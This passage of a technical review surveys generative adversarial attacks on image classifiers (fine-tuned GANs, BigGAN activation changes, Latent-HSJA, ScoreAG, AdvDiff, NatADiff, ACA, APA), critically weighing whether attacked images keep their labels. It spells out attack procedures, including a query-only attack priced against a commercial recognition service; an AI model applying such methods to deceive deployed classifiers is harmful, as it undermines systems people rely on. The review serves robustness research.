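Dunn and colleagues changed the generator permanently. They took a trained class-conditional GAN and continued its training with an extra loss term,

f_y(x) − max f_c(x) over all classes c ≠ y,

where f_c(x) is the target classifier's score for class c. The term becomes negative once the classifier prefers a wrong class to the intended class y. After this fine-tuning, a single pass through the generator usually gives a misclassified image.

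The ordinary GAN loss and the attack loss work against each other. When the group trained a new GAN on both from the start, the two gradients came to point in almost opposite directions, so the changes that best fooled the classifier made the images less realistic. Starting from a trained GAN reduced the conflict. The group also used the attack loss in only about one training step in ten, because otherwise it dominated training and made the images noticeably unrealistic.

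On MNIST, with fine-tuning, people gave the intended label to 80% of the images that fooled a certified classifier and 90% of those that fooled an ordinary one. Without fine-tuning, the figure for the certified classifier was 66%. These differences fit the fact that fine-tuning produces far more real errors for each mislabelled digit, and that real errors are easier to find in an ordinary classifier.

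To test realism, workers tried to pick out the one generated digit among ten. They failed 50% of the time, compared with the 90% expected if generated digits were indistinguishable from real ones. The failure rate was only 53% before fine-tuning, so most of the visible faults were already there. When workers compared one generated and one real digit, they mistook the generated one for the real one 24% of the time, compared with 21.8% for the AC-GAN search.

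Adversarial training quickly stopped the AC-GAN search but not this attack. In each round, Dunn and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original generator against the current classifier, added 80,000 of the copy's images to the training data and trained the classifier further. After thirty rounds, fine-tuning could still produce a generator that fooled the classifier most of the time. However, the group reports no human labels for these rounds. As the classifier improves, producing images of the wrong digit may become the easiest way for the generator to lower its loss, so some of the images counted as fooling the classifier could have been classified correctly.

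The same doubt applies to their ImageNet results, and people did not label those images as they had the MNIST ones. They fine-tuned BigGAN, and within 40 steps more than 99% of its images fooled the classifier. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong class took about 100 steps to succeed on more than 10% of images, and the Inception score typically fell from 70 to 12.

*AT-GAN*, by Wang and colleagues, also retrains a generator, but penalises each output for differing from what the original generator would have made from the same code. Dunn and colleagues object that this penalty leaves the attack less freedom to get around a defence, and that Wang and colleagues assume every image keeps its label when they calculate the success rate.

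### Adding to the activations inside BigGAN

The weights can also stay fixed while the attacker changes the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, did this with BigGAN. If a is the output of a layer, the attack replaces it with

a + σ · p,

where σ is the usual standard deviation of each number in a, and p is the change that the attacker searches for. The scaling stops one large change from swamping neurons that normally vary very little.

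The search uses the classifier's gradient to adjust p at all the chosen layers together. It first limits the total Euclidean length of the changes to 1, then raises the limit by 3% plus 0.1 after each step until the classifier gives the chosen wrong answer. It therefore finds a fairly small change, though not necessarily the smallest. The search takes about 100 steps, or roughly a minute per image. Human judges still had to check the results, and about 80% of the altered images in the experiments kept their label.

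The table gives the average size of the change needed to fool each classifier. Sizes are comparable only within a column, because the layers differ.

| Classifier | First six layers | Middle six layers | Last six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet-B4, ordinary training | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| ResNet-50, trained against Euclidean pixel attacks | 33 | 21 | 141 |
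| ResNet-50, trained against ℓ∞ pixel attacks | 29 | 22 | 102 |

Training against pixel attacks made the classifiers much harder to fool by altering the generator's last layers, which control texture, but about three times easier to fool by altering its first layers. Dunn and colleagues suggest that such training makes a classifier ignore fine texture and rely more on shapes and layout, including misleading ones. A pixel attack could not have found this weakness, because moving a large object changes far too many pixels.

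Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, used the method to look for faults they had planted in classifiers. One classifier had learned to call a building a palace under a clear sky and a castle under a cloudy one. The search altered only the generator's first six layers and had no information about the fault. The sky had visibly become cloudier in 67% of the palaces that the search turned into "castles", and clearer in 73% of the castles that it turned into "palaces". Across eight planted faults, the share of images that revealed the fault ranged from 9% to 94%. The researchers judged these images themselves and admit that this was partly subjective.

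### An attack that sees only the top answer

All these attacks need the classifier's gradients. Latent-HSJA, the method in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, needs only the name of the top class. Its attacker has a source photograph, which shows what people should see, and a target photograph, which the classifier already assigns to the desired wrong class. The attack has three steps:

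1. An encoder network finds StyleGAN2 codes for both photographs. Each code has 18 × 512 numbers, or 512 for every layer.
2. The search starts at the target's code and moves towards the source's code until the classifier's answer is about to change.
3. It queries the classifier on slightly different codes to estimate where the boundary between the two answers runs, moves along it to get closer to the source, and repeats.

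The group used up to 20,000 queries per image, which would cost about 20 dollars at the price it quotes for Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service that it also attacked. The reported success rate is 100%, but only because the search rejects any code for which the classifier stops giving the wrong answer. The attack is better judged by whether the final face looks like the source.

On a classifier that recognises 307 people, automatic scores placed Latent-HSJA's images closer to the source than those from the same search on pixels when both had 5,000 queries or fewer. At 20,000 queries, the pixel search was closer. The comparison favours Latent-HSJA because its images are scored against StyleGAN2's copy of the source instead of the original photograph, so the scores do not include any errors in the copy.

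Latent-HSJA had no human label study, although it needs one more than the StyleGAN attack by Poursaeed and colleagues does. That attack starts from a correct image and stops early, whereas Latent-HSJA starts from an image of the wrong person, the target, and has to move far enough away from it. If it runs out of queries too soon, the face may still resemble the target, which would make the classifier's answer reasonable. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) raises other objections: the GAN's codes give the search too few directions, the encoder introduces errors, and a generator trained on faces is of little use for other images.

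### Distance limits inside the generator

Without added pixel noise, the AC-GAN search returns only outputs of the trained generator, which gives some reason to trust their labels. That reason no longer applies directly once an attacker changes the inner layers. StyleGAN computes all its style values from a single vector w of 512 numbers, so changing thousands of style values separately almost always gives a combination that no w would produce. Later layers then receive feature maps unlike any they received in training, and that training does not ensure that an image of a kitchen will still show a kitchen after the change.

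Dunn and colleagues ran into this problem with a small MNIST generator in which some layers end with a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. They added their changes before that step, because adding them afterwards could have sent negative numbers to a layer that had never received any, and the images might not have been plausible. This precaution removes only the most obvious mismatch, since the layer can still receive unfamiliar combinations of positive numbers.

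Fine-tuning the weights replaces the generator's whole learned distribution with a new one, so earlier tests of the generator no longer apply. The discriminator still pushes the images towards the intended class, but the attack loss pushes against it.

Poursaeed and colleagues argue that their images stay close to real ones. In their two-dimensional plot of image features, their attack faces mix with real faces, while images from the AC-GAN search lie apart. Such a plot compares general appearance, so a man's face without its beard could fall among the real faces and still have the wrong label.

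In practice, a limit on how far the search may go protects the label. The StyleGAN attack stops after a few steps, the BigGAN attack restricts the size of p, and Latent-HSJA minimises the distance between codes. Each applies a version of the small-distance rule to the generator's internal values instead of to pixels. This allows more useful changes, because moving a bed across a room can require only a small change to those values. But a safe distance for one layer, class or generator may be too far for another, and finding the limit requires human labels. Na, Ji and Kim, who developed Latent-HSJA, report that the image is sometimes unusable even when the distance between codes is small.

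More recent work relies even more on closeness to the original. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) encodes a photograph with the VAE from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, alters the latent code to fool a classifier, and decodes the result. The decoder receives no class label and can reproduce pictures of almost anything, so it does not tend to keep a picture of a cat looking like a cat.

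## Steering a class-conditional diffusion model towards misclassified images

A class-conditional diffusion model receives the intended class at every denoising step, unlike the decoder in *Latent Transfer Attack*. If an attacker pushes the image towards a wrong answer during those steps, the model keeps pulling it back towards the intended class. *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) uses this idea in an attack called ScoreAG, which can make an image from pure noise or alter an existing photograph. The researchers had people label a sample of both kinds of image.

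### The guided score

Each denoising step uses the gradient ∇ log p(x_t | y), called the **score**, which gives the direction of small change that would make the noisy image x_t more probable for the intended class y. The score can be computed from the output of a network trained to predict noise. It equals −n̂/b_t, where n̂ is the predicted noise and b_t is the amount of noise mixed in at step t.

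The attacker wants an image of class y for which the classifier f returns some wrong class w. Let "f = w" mean that the classifier returns w for the finished image. Bayes' rule gives

p(x_t | y, f = w) = p(x_t | y) · p(f = w | x_t, y) / p(f = w | y).

Taking logarithms turns the right-hand side into a sum. The denominator does not depend on x_t, so it disappears from the gradient. Kollovieh and colleagues also multiply the classifier's term by a weight s_y, and the guided score becomes

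∇ log p(x_t | y) + s_y · ∇ log p(f = w | x_t, y).

The class-conditional score keeps the image in the intended class y, while the added guidance term makes the wrong prediction w more probable. With s_y = 0 the model generates ordinary images of class y, and with s_y = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule unchanged. Lowering s_y makes the attack gentler, because the sampler weights each image roughly in proportion to the classifier's confidence in w raised to the power s_y. An image with 1% confidence in w gets 1% of the weight of an image with 100% confidence when s_y = 1, and 56% when s_y = 0.125.

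The formula does not protect against generator label errors. A sampler that followed it exactly at s_y = 1 would return the same mix of images as drawing images of class y at random and keeping those classified as w. Guidance only finds these images much faster, so the false-finds example applies here too.

### Classifying an image that isn't finished

The classifier's term, p(f = w | x_t, y), is hard to compute because x_t is noisy and could still turn into many different images. The term is the classifier's average probability of w over all of them, so to estimate it, the attacker would have to denoise x_t into many finished images at every step.

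Kollovieh and colleagues replace the average with a single guess at the finished image. Since x_t = a_t·x₀ + b_t·n, removing all the predicted noise at once gives

x̂₀ = (x_t − b_t·n̂) / a_t.

The attacker runs the classifier on x̂₀ and computes how a change in x_t would alter the classifier's confidence in w. An ordinary classifier is enough. Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol, who introduced classifier guidance in 2021, used a classifier that also takes the noise level into account.

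The guess x̂₀ is poor at the start of sampling and good at the end. Early on, it is close to a blurry average of all the images that x_t might become, and the classifier's output for a blurry image may differ from its average output for the sharp ones. The calculation is also slow because the gradient has to pass back through the diffusion network as well as the classifier. On ImageNet-sized photographs, ScoreAG took 79 seconds per image, compared with 15 seconds for the same model without guidance and less than half a second for a standard pixel attack. The attacker also needs a full copy of the classifier.

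### Turning up the attack

The group tested images generated from scratch at several values of s_y. With no guidance, a WideResNet (a common type of image classifier) was about as accurate on the generated images as on real ones. Its accuracy was substantially lower at s_y = 0.125, and at s_y = 1 it fell below the 10% expected from random guessing on CIFAR-10.

They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance, or **FID**. To compute it, one runs the real and the generated images through a standard recognition network and compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the network's features for the two sets:

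FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ ).

A lower FID means the two sets are more alike. FID stayed low at s_y = 0.125 and the images remained coherent up to 0.5, but at 1 their quality was noticeably worse. Bayes' rule gives s_y = 1, so the decline may come from the rough guess x̂₀, or images that a classifier gets wrong may be worse on average.

A low FID does not show that the images match their labels, because FID compares whole sets of images and ignores the class each image was meant to show. If a model drew good trucks when asked for cars and good cars when asked for trucks, its FID would not change.

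### Starting from a photograph

To alter an existing photograph x*, the attack adds a term that pulls the estimated image towards it. The guided score is then

∇ log p(x_t | y) + s_y · ∇ log f(w | x̂₀) − ½ s_x · ∇ ‖x* − x̂₀‖²,

where f(w | x̂₀) is the classifier's confidence in w. The weight s_x controls how closely the result follows the photograph. The squared distance comes from treating x* as x̂₀ plus normally distributed noise. The attack still starts from random noise, so it rebuilds the whole picture instead of adding something to it. This version uses much larger values of s_y, between 32 and 96 on CIFAR-10, partly because the attack has to compete with the pull of the photograph.

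The attack sets no fixed limit on the distance, but a larger s_x shortens it. With s_y = 48, raising s_x from 16 to 64 reduced the median Euclidean distance on CIFAR-10 from 1.12 to 0.43, below the customary limit of 0.5. The attack remained almost as effective, with the ordinary classifier's accuracy rising only from 0.10% to 0.34%.

In the main comparison, the group raised s_y whenever an attack failed, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets. A targeted pixel attack also reduced accuracy to 0%, so the result doesn't show that ScoreAG is stronger. The photographs that are hardest to misclassify also end up with the highest s_y, which probably makes them the most likely to stop showing the class they are labelled with.

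The same diffusion model can also clean attacked images if one drops the class label and the classifier's term and keeps only the pull towards the attacked image. With this step in front of an ordinary classifier, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 90% and 92% under attack. The attacks were built without access to the cleaning step, so the result does not cover an attacker who can also use that step's gradients.

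### The missing fish

The group's most striking example is an ImageNet photograph of a tiger shark with a small fish nearby. ScoreAG produced a clean-looking version without the fish, and the classifier's answer changed to "hammer shark". At least one colour value changed by 188 on the 0 to 255 scale, so an attack limited to changes of 8 could not have produced this image. A standard pixel attack allowed equally large changes either covered the picture with obvious noise or destroyed its content.

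Kollovieh and colleagues conclude that details like the fish are important cues for the classifier. That is plausible, but ScoreAG also changed other parts of the picture slightly, and one of those changes may have caused the misclassification. Removing only the fish would have been a simple test. If the fish was the cause, the classifier made a clear mistake, since a shark's species does not depend on what fish are near it.

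It is harder to say whether the altered animal is still a tiger shark. Many people could not tell, and the group chose CIFAR-10 for its human study partly because datasets like ImageNet contain many classes that only experts can distinguish. Several of the group's other ImageNet examples also involve similar classes, such as a golden retriever that the classifier labels a cocker spaniel and a football helmet that it labels a crash helmet. For such pairs, a small change to the object could make the classifier's label reasonable. The group writes that most of its synthetic indigo buntings, a kind of bird, have the right content, which implies that some do not.

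### Attacking adversarially trained classifiers

The difference between ScoreAG and pixel attacks was largest on classifiers trained to resist pixel attacks. The group used six CIFAR-10 classifiers that Jiequan Cui, Zekai Wang, ShengYun Peng and their respective colleagues published in 2023. Some were trained against ℓ∞ attacks with a limit of 8/255, and others against Euclidean attacks with a limit of 0.5. APGD is an improved version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

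| Classifier | Trained against | No attack | APGD | Targeted APGD | ScoreAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui network | ℓ∞ | 92.2 | 70.4 | 68.4 | 47.7 |
| Wang network, smaller | ℓ∞ | 92.4 | 70.1 | 68.0 | 45.3 |
| Wang network, larger | ℓ∞ | 93.3 | 73.3 | 71.4 | 41.5 |
| Peng network | ℓ∞ | 93.3 | 73.7 | 71.8 | 38.9 |
| Wang network, smaller | Euclidean | 95.2 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 38.5 |
| Wang network, larger | Euclidean | 95.5 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 41.4 |

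The classifiers were 38% to 48% accurate under ScoreAG, compared with 68% to 86% under the pixel attacks. The two ℓ∞ classifiers that were most accurate under the pixel attacks were the least accurate under ScoreAG.

Kollovieh and colleagues attribute the gap to a more comprehensive test, because most pixel attacks search only the edge of the permitted distance. A simpler explanation is that ScoreAG had no distance limit. Targeted APGD found errors within a distance of 0.5 for only about one photograph in nine on the Euclidean-trained classifiers, so most of the ScoreAG images that fooled them are probably more than 0.5 away.

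The labels may also be wrong, because the accuracy figures assume that every altered image still shows what the original photograph showed, and nobody checked this for the images made against robust classifiers. Bartoldson and colleagues found that pixel attacks on a robust classifier can produce invalid images even at a limit of 8/255, and an attack with no limit may change what the image shows more often. Such changes would count as classifier errors in ScoreAG's results, which could also explain part of the change in ranking.

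The robust classifiers did even worse at higher resolution. On a subset of ImageNet, ScoreAG left two of them with 2.5% and 4.1% accuracy. An attack limited by a learned measure of visual similarity left them with 1.6% and 8.8%, and took about one second per image. Unlimited attacks in general defeat these classifiers, so the figures do not show an advantage for diffusion models in particular. Any advantage diffusion models have would be that more of the images keep their label.

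### Sixty people and two hundred images

To test this, the group recruited 60 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and asked them to sort 200 CIFAR-10-style images into the ten classes or "Other / I don't know". The images came in four sets of 50, each spread evenly over the classes:

- real photographs;
- the same kind of photographs after alteration by ScoreAG;
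- synthetic images made without guidance;
- synthetic images made with s_y = 0.125, of which the group kept only those that the classifier got wrong.

Raters saw the attacked images first, so that they would not already have seen clean ones. Each image's label was the most common answer among the 60 raters. The table shows how often that label and the classifier's answer matched the intended class.

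| Images | Classifier, % | People, % |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 98 | 100 |
| Altered photographs | 2 | 94 |
| Synthetic, no guidance | 94 | 94 |
| Synthetic, guided and misclassified | 0 | 70 |

Only three in 50 of the altered photographs failed, compared with none of the originals, and chance could easily explain the difference. The altered photographs were an average distance of 0.68 from the originals, which is 36% above the customary limit. This is hard to reconcile with the stated settings of s_x = 16 and s_y = 48, because the group elsewhere reports a median distance of 1.12 for them. The study may have used a stronger pull towards the original photographs than it states.

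For images made from scratch, agreement fell from 94% (47 of 50 images) without guidance to 70% (35 of 50) with it. A fall this large would occur by chance only a few times in a thousand. Both sets came from the same model, so the fall is evidence that selecting images the classifier gets wrong also selects images the generator got wrong. The guided figure is imprecise because it comes from only 50 images. Its 95% interval runs from about 56% to 81%, compared with about 84% to 98% for the unguided set.

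Suppose the generator draws the wrong thing 6% of the time, as in the unguided set, and the classifier gets 2% of correct images wrong, as with the real photographs. By the earlier formula, about 76% of the misclassified images an attacker collected without guidance would be false finds, and people would agree with the intended class for only about a quarter of them. The 6% rests on three images and the 2% on one, so this estimate is very rough. Still, the 70% agreement with guidance is far higher, which suggests that guidance produced many real errors instead of only collecting the generator's mistakes.

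Guidance may also have produced some new generator errors, because guiding an image towards "truck" can turn a car into a truck. If the generator's error rate had stayed at 6%, a false share of 30% would mean that the classifier misclassified about 20% of all guided images and about 15% of the correctly drawn ones. If it misclassified more than about 20% of all guided images, guidance must have made generator errors more common. To separate the two effects, people would also have to label guided images that the group had not filtered.

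The order of the images could also have affected the comparison, because raters saw the guided images before the unguided ones, when they had less practice with tiny, blurry pictures. But the altered photographs also came early and still reached 94%, so lack of practice is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

The 70% rate is lower than in most of the AC-GAN tests, but those tests used images that are easier to label. Kollovieh and colleagues call the result good because random guessing would give 10%. Seven usable images in ten is plenty for an attacker who can look at each image before using it.

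### Other places to add the gradient

Three related attacks also push the image towards misclassification during denoising, but they use the target classifier differently.

AdvDiff, introduced by Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, starts from the same Bayes' rule. After each denoising step it moves the noisy image in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence in w:

x_{t−1} ← x_{t−1} + s · σ_t² · ∇ log f(w | x_{t−1}),

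where s is a weight and σ_t is the size of the random noise used in that step. The classifier receives the noisy image directly instead of an estimate of the finished one. This makes the gradient cheaper, but ordinary classifiers cannot recognise very noisy images, and Dai and colleagues accept that the guidance has little effect early on.

AdvDiff also improves its starting noise. It generates an image, computes the gradient of the classifier's confidence on that image, adds the gradient to the original noise, and generates again. The derivation wrongly assumes that the starting noise and the finished image are close together, so the method has weak theoretical support, even if it works in practice. Very large weights on the gradient produced noisy images.

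*AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) runs ordinary PGD on the partly denoised image after every denoising step, using up to 25 PGD steps each time on ImageNet. The attack pushes the image away from the correct class without targeting a particular wrong one, and the limit on each change follows the model's noise schedule. The next denoising step then removes the most conspicuous traces of the attack.

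AdvDiffuser can also start from a photograph. It computes a map of the regions that most affect the classifier's output for the correct class, then alters mainly the rest of the image. This should protect the main object if the classifier relies on it. But the map comes from the classifier under attack, so if that classifier relied on another fish in the picture to recognise a shark, the map would protect that fish rather than the shark.

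*ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) combines both approaches. Like AdvDiff, it adds the gradient to the noisy image and updates the starting noise. It can also preserve parts of a photograph, using a different kind of map. For face recognition, it uses an estimate of the clean image because the target model was trained on clean images. The same reason would apply to ordinary classifiers, but the attack still uses the noisy image for them.

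| Attack | Image given to the classifier | Where the gradient enters | Evidence about labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScoreAG | estimate of the finished image | the score, at every step | 60 people, CIFAR-10 |
| AdvDiff | noisy image | after each step, and in the starting noise | 20 people, MNIST |
| AdvDiffuser | partly denoised image | PGD after each step | main comparisons use automatic scores |
| ScoreAdv | noisy image (clean estimate for faces) | after each step, and in the starting noise | automatic scores only |

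### How far the labels were checked

Dai and colleagues showed 20 people 50 digits from AdvDiff and 50 from their own version of the AC-GAN search, and asked them to point out any whose label had flipped. They flagged a digit in 102 of the 1,000 judgements for AdvDiff and 425 of the 1,000 for the AC-GAN search. Each set of judgements covers only 50 images, so the AdvDiff result is equivalent to all 20 people flagging about five digits.

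The AC-GAN figure is surprisingly high, because people rejected only about 11% to 15% of the images in the original MNIST experiments. The classifiers were different, and so was the question people were asked. People who are told to look for flipped labels may find more of them. The new version of the search may also have been worse than the original. AdvDiff's lead over the AC-GAN search is therefore less certain than it appears from the two totals.

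The group had no human labels for ImageNet and relied on automatic scores. AdvDiff fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 99.8% of the time, and guidance raised the diffusion model's FID from 12.3 to 16.2. To detect flipped labels, the group used recall, which normally measures how much of the variety in real images a generator covers. Recall rose from 0.21 to 0.35 with the BigGAN search, but only from 0.73 to 0.75 with AdvDiff. More flipped labels could raise recall, but so could more variety within the correct class.

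One version of AdvDiff pushes away from the correct class instead of towards a particular wrong one. Its images transferred much better to other classifiers, with a success rate of 52.0% on a ResNet-152, compared with 20.5% for the standard version, but its FID was worse, at 22.8. This guidance directly opposes the class label given to the diffusion model, so its images probably need a human check more than the standard version's do.

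On CelebA, Chen and colleagues report success rates of 99.1% for AdvDiffuser and 91.1% for the AC-GAN search. Song and colleagues gave the same 91.1% as the share of their CelebA images in which people still saw the intended class. If the figure was copied from there, and the 99.1% only counts how often the classifier was fooled, the two numbers measure different things. The FID comparison, 8.4 for AdvDiffuser and 15.6 for the AC-GAN, is easier to accept and fits the AC-GAN's failure to draw some of the faces coherently.

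Huang and Tang tested ScoreAdv on ten ImageNet classifiers. Images made to fool VGG19, an older network, also succeeded 85.7% of the time on a classifier with a very different design, compared with 60.3% for AdvDiff. Such a result is ambiguous without human labels, because if the attack has turned a dog into a cat, every accurate classifier will stop labelling the image "dog" and the attack will seem to have succeeded against all of them.

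Pan, Chen and Zhang (2025) make a different criticism in *DiffAdvMAP*, that each existing diffusion attack suits only particular attack conditions. A class-conditional model is also limited to the classes in its training data, a limit that attacks using text prompts largely avoid.

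## Natural-looking errors from text-to-image models

A text-to-image model accepts any written prompt, so an attacker can request any class that has a name, or a mixture, such as "banana and burger", that no single class label covers. Collins, French and colleagues (2025) use such mixtures in *NatADiff* to attack ImageNet classifiers. They use Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate an object of the intended class with some features of a wrong class, because they think many real photographs fool classifiers in the same way.

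### Real photographs that classifiers get wrong

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues collected real, unaltered photographs that ImageNet classifiers get wrong. They named the collection ImageNet-A (A for adversarial) and called the photographs natural adversarial examples. Surveys such as *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) have adopted the term.

Collins and colleagues show how a ResNet-50, a standard classifier, labels three of these photographs. It mistakes a school bus beside snowbanks for a snowplow, a snail for a cockroach, and a power switch for a pay phone. They then mapped where a small change to each picture would most raise the score of the wrong class. In the first picture, these areas were around the bus and the snowbanks, and they infer that the network has learned to associate vehicles beside snow with snowplows. Three maps are weak evidence, but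 the idea would explain why the same photograph often fools several classifiers, since classifiers trained on similar photographs can pick up the same misleading cues.

### What the sampler does at each step

Stable Diffusion removes noise from a compressed version of the image, and a VAE decoder turns the result into pixels. Classifier-free guidance makes the image follow the prompt more closely by running the network with and without the prompt and exaggerating the difference between the two predictions. NatADiff's prompt for the intended class y is just the class name, which can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has one "crane" class for the bird and another for the machine.

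Suppose y is "burger" and the wrong class w is "banana". At each step the sampler does the following:

1. It predicts the noise three times: with no prompt (n̂₀), with "burger" (n̂_y), and with "banana and burger" (n̂_wy).
2. It combines the predictions into n̂ = n̂₀ + ω(1 − μ)(n̂_y − n̂₀) + ρμ(n̂_wy − n̂₀).
3. Once the step number t has fallen to 700 (sampling starts near 1,000), it also uses the target classifier. It estimates the finished image from n̂, makes several transformed copies, and averages the classifier's raw scores over them. From these it computes the direction g, scaled to length 1, that makes w more probable. It then replaces n̂ with n̂ − s·b_t·g.
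4. It removes a little of the predicted noise. While t is between 500 and 800, it then adds fresh noise and goes back to step 1, until it has made five passes.

The last term in step 2 is **boundary guidance**, which pulls the image towards pictures that contain both classes. The weight μ sets its share. In the main experiments ω and ρ were 7.5 and μ was 0.2, so the pull towards "burger" had a weight of 6 and the pull towards "banana and burger" had 1.5.

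The transformed copies in step 3 make the sampler less likely to add a hidden pixel attack to the image. Rotating, cropping or shifting an image often destroys a finely tuned pixel pattern, so averaging the gradient over several copies favours larger, visible features. The extra passes in step 4 help the diffusion model repair damage that the guidance has done to the image.

If the classifier doesn't output w, the attack raises s and tries again, up to five times in all. Each image takes about 103 seconds. The attacker can choose w at random or use the class whose name is most similar to y according to CLIP, an OpenAI model that maps text and images into a shared space. Collins and colleagues call the second version untargeted.

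### Success against other classifiers

They made 2,000 images for each version of the attack. The table gives the results for attacks that used the gradients of a ResNet-50. The third column gives averages across eight other ImageNet classifiers, calculated from the published figures. The AdvDiff rows come from the group's own runs of that method with Stable Diffusion. ACA, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*, edits real photographs. The last two columns use FID, a measure of the distance between two sets of images, to compare each attack's images with ordinary ImageNet validation photographs and with ImageNet-A.

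| Images | ResNet-50 wrong, % | Other classifiers wrong, % | FID, validation | FID, ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 5.3 | 5.7 | 58.0 | 94.7 |
| PGD | 99.4 | 7.3 | not reported | not reported |
| ACA | 78.8 | 49.6 | 65.0 | 77.9 |
| AdvDiff, random wrong class | 99.6 | 31.4 | 48.9 | 92.4 |
| AdvDiff, similar wrong class | 99.9 | 38.9 | 50.2 | 92.7 |
| NatADiff, random wrong class | 96.9 | 51.8 | 66.5 | 77.3 |
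| NatADiff, similar wrong class | 99.3 | 64.3 | 51.4 | 95.9 |

All the attacks except ACA fool the ResNet-50 almost every time, but NatADiff's images fool the other classifiers far more often than images from PGD or AdvDiff do. Two of those classifiers are adversarially trained, and they misclassify between 55% and 67% of the NatADiff images.

Boundary guidance contributed only a small part of the gain over AdvDiff. With a random wrong class, the average error over all nine classifiers was 56.8% at μ = 0.2 and 52.1% at μ = 0, which turns boundary guidance off, compared with 39.0% for AdvDiff. Removing the transformed copies had a larger effect, lowering the average to 48.7%.

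The table also lacks a baseline error rate for Stable Diffusion images made without any attack. In a small test with very weak guidance, aimed at the large network ViT-H, only 30% of 50 images fooled ViT-H, but the other eight classifiers still got 28.5% wrong on average. Ordinary Stable Diffusion images may therefore cause many of these errors, because they show the wrong thing, show a different meaning of the name, or have a style that classifiers handle badly. If so, much of AdvDiff's 31.4% is not due to the attack, and NatADiff's contribution is smaller than it looks.

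The FID between the generated images and the validation photographs rose to 88.0 for attacks on ViT-H itself with a random wrong class. Collins and colleagues concede that visible faults in these images inflate the success rate.

### Do the images resemble natural errors?

A lower FID from ImageNet-A should mean that the generated images are more like real photographs that classifiers get wrong. NatADiff scores 77.3 when the wrong class is chosen at random, much better than AdvDiff's 92.4. When the wrong class is similar to the correct one, NatADiff fools other classifiers most often but scores 95.9, slightly worse than AdvDiff and about the same as ordinary photographs.

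Collins and colleagues' explanation is that natural errors often blend features of very different classes, and that choosing w at random imitates this better. However, the score is already 78.9 at μ = 0, so boundary guidance itself barely changes it. ACA scores 77.9 without mixing in a wrong class. The group suggests that ACA's low score comes from the photographs it edits, but those photographs score 94.7.

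FID is a rough measure for this purpose. AdvDiff's images score closer to the validation set than the unaltered photographs do, probably because of the number and mix of images in each set. Since FID ignores labels, a set of images could also move closer to ImageNet-A without containing any classifier errors.

### Burger or banana?

A mixture of two classes makes the true label harder to define. In one of the group's examples, the intended class is "burger" and the wrong class is "banana". The label "banana" would be a clear mistake if the attack produced a burger with an oddly yellow, curved bun, but not if it put slices of banana in the burger, because the picture would then contain both. An ImageNet classifier has to give one answer, so choosing the second object would be hard to count as an error. A legitimate image must be one that people confidently assign to one class, and a picture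 that shows both may not qualify.

Collins and colleagues saw this happen when they raised μ. Some images contained both objects, and in others the wrong class had completely replaced the intended one. The value of μ at which this began varied between pairs of classes. The automatic scores did not reveal the problem, since the average error over the nine classifiers rose to 69.5% at μ = 0.5 and the FID from the validation photographs improved. They chose μ = 0.2 after looking through the images.

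Twenty-two people then viewed 60 images made with the ResNet-50's gradients. They said that an image contained the intended class in 91% of answers, the wrong class in 7% and neither in 2%. Even if 9% of all the images did not contain the intended class, that could not explain error rates above 50% on other classifiers.

The study has two gaps, though. Participants could not answer "both", so a burger with banana in it would probably have counted as a success. The images also came from 148 classes that the group picked because they are easy to recognise. When the attack uses a wrong class similar to the true one, the two are often dog breeds, and most people could not say which breed is right. This version of the attack has the highest transfer, but it also produces many of the images whose labels are hardest to check.

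Defences also don't show whether the classifier is wrong or the image really has changed class. When the ResNet-50 averaged its predictions over cropped, rotated and greyscale copies of each image, PGD's success rate fell from 99.4% to 14.5%, while NatADiff's, using a wrong class similar to the true one, fell only from 99.3% to 96.6%. This is good evidence that the ResNet-50 responds to visible content in NatADiff's images and not to a fragile pixel pattern, but an image that really had changed class would also keep its new label under this defence.

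### Editing a real photograph

An attacker who starts from a photograph already has a label that people have checked. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) allows large edits as long as they stay faithful to what the original shows.

ACA first runs Stable Diffusion's denoising process backwards, from the photograph to the noise that would reproduce it. It then changes this noise in the direction that makes a classifier more likely to be wrong, and denoises the result. Computing the full gradient through every denoising step would take a lot of memory, so ACA computes the gradient at the finished latent image and multiplies it by a constant. The abstract of *Content-Based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues) reports average gains of 13.3% to 50.4% over earlier attacks on ordinary classifiers.

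In its slides, *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* assumes that a generator trained on natural images will itself keep the edited image realistic, and this assumption serves as the check on the result. But a realistic image may no longer match its original label, since edits to a photograph of a dog can produce a realistic wolf.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, criticise ACA for this reason. They found that even slight changes to the starting noise can severely alter the content, and that a search which rewards both similarity and attack success tends to increase attack success by giving up similarity. Their method, APA, separates the two goals.

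In the first stage, APA trains a small set of extra weights, known as a LoRA, on the single photograph under attack. The reward is

R = −E ‖n − n̂(z_t)‖²,

where z_t is the compressed photograph with noise n added and n̂ is the model's prediction of that noise. A high reward means that the model reproduces this photograph well, and after the training it does so even if the starting noise changes somewhat.

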